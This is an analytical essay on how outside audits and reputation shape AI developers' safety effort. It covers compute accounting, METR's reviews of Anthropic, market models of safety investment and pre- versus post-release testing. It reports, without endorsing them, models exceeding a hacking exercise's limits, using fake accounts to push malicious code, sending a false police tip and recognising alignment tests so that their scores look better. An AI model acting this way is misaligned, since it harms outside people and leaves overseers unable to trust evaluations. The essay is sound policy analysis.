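*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter system in which each company logs every job that runs on its chips and auditors check the logs. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. They want to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, which in their example takes 66 percent of computing power without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. If they mean percentage points, an error of 6 is tolerable for that purpose but too large for checking a safety budget like Anthropic's, which is at most 6 percent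 of the total.

Computing power is a poor measure of effort, because reading incident reports carefully uses hardly any and a pointless experiment can use a lot.

Auditors who work inside a company can see much more. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic began in October to give six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk. The assumption that effort is hidden therefore holds for the public but is weakening for a few auditors. If those auditors could certify a company's safety effort, regulators and customers could reward it directly, by law or by contract, and would depend less on reputation.

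### What the audience sees

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's study of its research speed, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa notes that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. So competition on speed makes public findings less precise, apart from any effect it has on safety effort.

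The news coverage then dropped most of the uncertainty. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

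An audience that takes a noisy finding too seriously gives developers more reason to work. If a finding's precision is 1/4 but the audience treats it as if it were 1, effort in the basic example is 1/2 instead of 1/5. But the audience also misjudges developers more often, because it mistakes luck for skill.

Experts also disagree about how much of the speed-up METR found was caused by AI. METR's best guess is about 80 percent, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour alone then raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments,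 and that this accounts for much of the gain. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments.

It is unclear whether the finding hurt Anthropic's reputation. A regulator may worry about a company that is speeding up, but an investor may want its shares, and Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing by late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Holmstrom's model has one audience that rewards one kind of ability, but when a developer has several audiences, the same audit may make it look dangerous to some and valuable to others.

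### Whether a safety reputation pays

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows how safety could pay even for a developer that never takes the blame for accidents. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Events happen in this order:

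1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each company bargains with the developer over an access fee.
3. Each company adds safety training of its own, using its own data.
4. The companies compete for customers.

A safer model saves the companies money on accidents and on their own training, so they are willing to pay more for it. But the developer gets only part of that saving. If it charges a subscription and the companies still do some safety training themselves, it chooses a safety level of

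n = (φ·m·ρ·λ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

Here φ is the developer's bargaining power, m is the number of companies, and ρ measures how well the developer's training carries over to the companies' tasks. Both φ and ρ range from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety data costs the companies λ and the developer λ_p. Setting φ = 1 in the same formula gives the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. In an illustrative calculation with φ = ρ = 1/2, the developer supplies only a quarter of that level. The companies would gain as a group by paying for more, but they don't do so when each bargains separately.

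Competition between the travel agencies has the opposite effect. Each wants lower accident costs than its rivals, so together they invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of safety costs and its omission of competition between the companies.

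The companies in Tsoy's model know how much the developer has invested when they bargain, but real customers mostly don't. A customer that can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one has no reason to pay extra for the safe one. By extension of Tsoy's argument, an audit would help most if customers could read it before signing contracts. That favours auditing before release, or at least before the big sales.

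Tsoy's main analysis has only one developer, so it doesn't cover developers racing each other to release models. It covers everyday errors such as toxic answers but not catastrophes, whose damages a business such as a travel agency could hardly pay. It also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

Older theory focused on speed. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) builds on a 2020 model in which companies race for one big prize. A company that skips safety work moves faster and usually wins, unless it causes a disaster or a regulator catches it. If skipping safety doubles a company's speed, the prize is large and nobody is checking, the payoffs imply that society would prefer careful companies when careless ones have more than a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The companies themselves settle on being careful only when that chance is above about 83 percent.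 (The paper prints both inequalities the wrong way round.) A regulator that is likely to catch careless companies can close this gap.

These race models are now mainly of historical interest, because developers no longer seem to be competing for a single prize. METR alone published pre-release evaluations of three Anthropic models between June and September 2026. Holmstrom's model better fits frequent releases to the same customers, since a bad result today can reduce sales a few months later. But delaying a release costs money, and there is little direct evidence that a good safety record wins business. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it valued its technical lead more than some extra credibility, though it may also have thought that speeding up its rivals would be dangerous.

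### Tests before release

The following cases show what developers changed after outsiders found something. They can't show which audit timing makes developers work harder on safety, because none of them measures safety effort and nobody varied the timing at random.

The British and American government institutes have found faults that developers fixed before launch, as Brundage and colleagues reported. Reputation doesn't explain these fixes well, because developers' published accounts often leave out what the testers did. Law doesn't explain them well either, because the tests were largely voluntary. Most likely, the testers showed engineers specific faults while there was still time to fix them, and the engineers didn't want to release a faulty product.

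Other early tests have been fairly limited. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on background trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary.

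Both evaluations mainly tested how well the model could do AI research. In the reputation model, such a finding should have little effect on safety effort, because it reveals little about a developer's effort or ability in safety work.

A different problem with tests of how a model behaves is that the model may recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score overstates how well it behaves otherwise.

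The audience could correct for this if it knew how inflated the score was, but even the experts don't know. After Mythos 5 behaved badly in one of the institute's tests, newer models did better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

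In the reputation model, this uncertainty is extra noise in the early audit. In the basic example with an early audit and a later record, the noise in the audit has a variance of 1. These illustrative figures show what happens if test awareness adds to it:

| Variance added by test awareness | Precision of the early audit | Development effort | Operating effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
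| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Running more tests improves precision only up to a limit if awareness of being tested adds the same error to all of them. Ten tests with independent errors are together ten times as precise as one. But if each test's own error and the shared error both have a variance of 1, the ten together have a precision (1/variance) of only 0.91, and no number of tests can raise it above 1.

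Test awareness may also misdirect developers' remaining safety effort. Training that makes a model better at spotting tests, even by accident, could raise its score without making it safer. Records of real use avoid this problem, so test awareness is a reason to rely more on evidence from after release.

However, the 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently. If a model suspects a test just as often when it is talking to customers, it might behave the same way in both settings, and the early audit would lose nothing.

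### Findings after release

Sometimes a government orders a change. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Legal power explains Anthropic's withdrawal and direct pressure explains OpenAI's limited release, without anyone having to revise their opinion of either developer's ability. Both companies changed who could use their models, which isn't the same as doing more safety work.

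The summer's incidents are harder to explain with the reputation model. On 4 August, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer does so as standard, so in this case it was the auditor that changed its practice.

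By the end of August, Anthropic had announced changes to its alignment and security work and was planning an independent review by METR. Concern for its reputation is a plausible reason for these steps, since the incidents were public by then. Other plausible reasons are legal risk, since its models had entered other people's systems, and a wish to prevent further incidents.

The fourth incident is better evidence that an audit can increase effort. Anthropic found it only because it was preparing records for METR, and the discovery led it to search more than 3,000 times as many records as before. Holmstrom's model predicts extra work before an expected audit. But the audit may also have helped simply because people sometimes notice problems when they collect files for an outsider.

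On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

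Anthropic announced the suspension and the incidents together, so criticism of the disclosure can't have caused the suspension, though the company may have expected the criticism. There was also political pressure. Nine days before the announcement, METR's president, Chris Painter, had given the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have most clearly affected what the company writes. Better arguments in those reports are useful, but they aren't evidence of safer models. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the report didn't adequately support this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its account of a staff survey. METR expected the company to revise the public version. It had also expected revisions to the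 public version of a separate report on sabotage after reviewing two drafts in March (METR, 2026).

The August report drew stronger criticism. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that, in July, Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

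Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic may have been responding to METR's criticism, given the timing. But securities law also punishes companies that mislead investors, and Anthropic's reputation was about to matter to a larger audience than ever before. Criticism, law and reputation all gave it reason to make the statement, so nobody can tell from this case which of them mattered.

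Developers report some faults themselves. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several that the August report covers, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A company would be less willing to report such faults if each one led to a permanent flag.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. As in the government institutes' tests, outsiders gave the company a list of specific faults, which probably explains the patches better than a general concern for reputation does.

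### Release dates or a fixed schedule

Many of these failures had nothing to do with a public release. Anthropic's four hacking incidents all happened during tests, and one involved an early version of a model. Developers also use models internally long before customers get them. The August risk report covers the unreleased Model 2, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. An audit that starts shortly before launch comes too late to affect how carefully the company first treats such a model, and it may never happen if the company doesn't release the model.

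This matters more as AI does more of the research. An unreleased model can write the code that trains its successor, so a fault in it could spread to later models before any outsider has examined it.

Some auditors have therefore stopped waiting for releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed four-week period. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control, according to METR. Its access in 2026 has varied a good deal:

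| What METR examined | Timing | What METR could use | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside four companies | Fixed period, February to March | Internal models, with their written reasoning; non-public evidence | Could withhold non-public evidence |
| Mythos 5.1 | Before release in September | Ten business days of queries; information from Anthropic | Could review and edit |
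| Misalignment section of the August risk report | After the report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Anthropic's research speed | 12 August to 29 October | Internal data; about 15 staff interviews | Could redact, and did so heavily |

The studies that weren't tied to a launch mostly went deeper. The misalignment review was an exception: it was relatively lightweight by its own description, and the reviewers read only what Anthropic had written. Auditing without a release deadline gives auditors more time but doesn't guarantee them access.

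It does remove some of the deadline pressure, since a serious finding in the middle of an ordinary quarter doesn't hold up a launch.

That pressure is also the best argument for auditing at release. A developer badly wants to launch, so an authority that can delay the launch has leverage, whereas missing a scheduled audit has no consequences unless the law imposes a penalty. Release also exposes a model to far more people, some of whom will try to misuse it, and the developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. And a launch gives the audience a clear time to read the findings, just before it decides whether to buy.

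Audits on a fixed schedule can be out of date by the time they appear. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July. METR's reviews of the report came out 14 and 16 weeks later, and by then METR had published pre-release evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, 16 weeks brought about as much progress as seven months used to.

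More frequent checks would help with this, and they would also strengthen the reputation incentive. In the example where effort settled at 0.46, it settles at 0.62 if each period has four equally good audits instead of one and their errors are independent. This works only if the audits can detect the effort. Running four full audits each period would also be expensive, so most of the extra checks would have to be automated or narrow.

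Auditors could also move the checkpoint from public release to the day when most employees get the model. Brinsa explains that METR already uses that date to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, and Anthropic has its own review before internal deployment. An outside check at that point would come while engineers could still change the model fairly easily, and before it did much of the company's work. Developers would resist publishing the result, since rivals would learn what they were building. Unless the findings were published at launch, the check would therefore have to rely on showing engineers what to fix and on someone's power to refuse approval.
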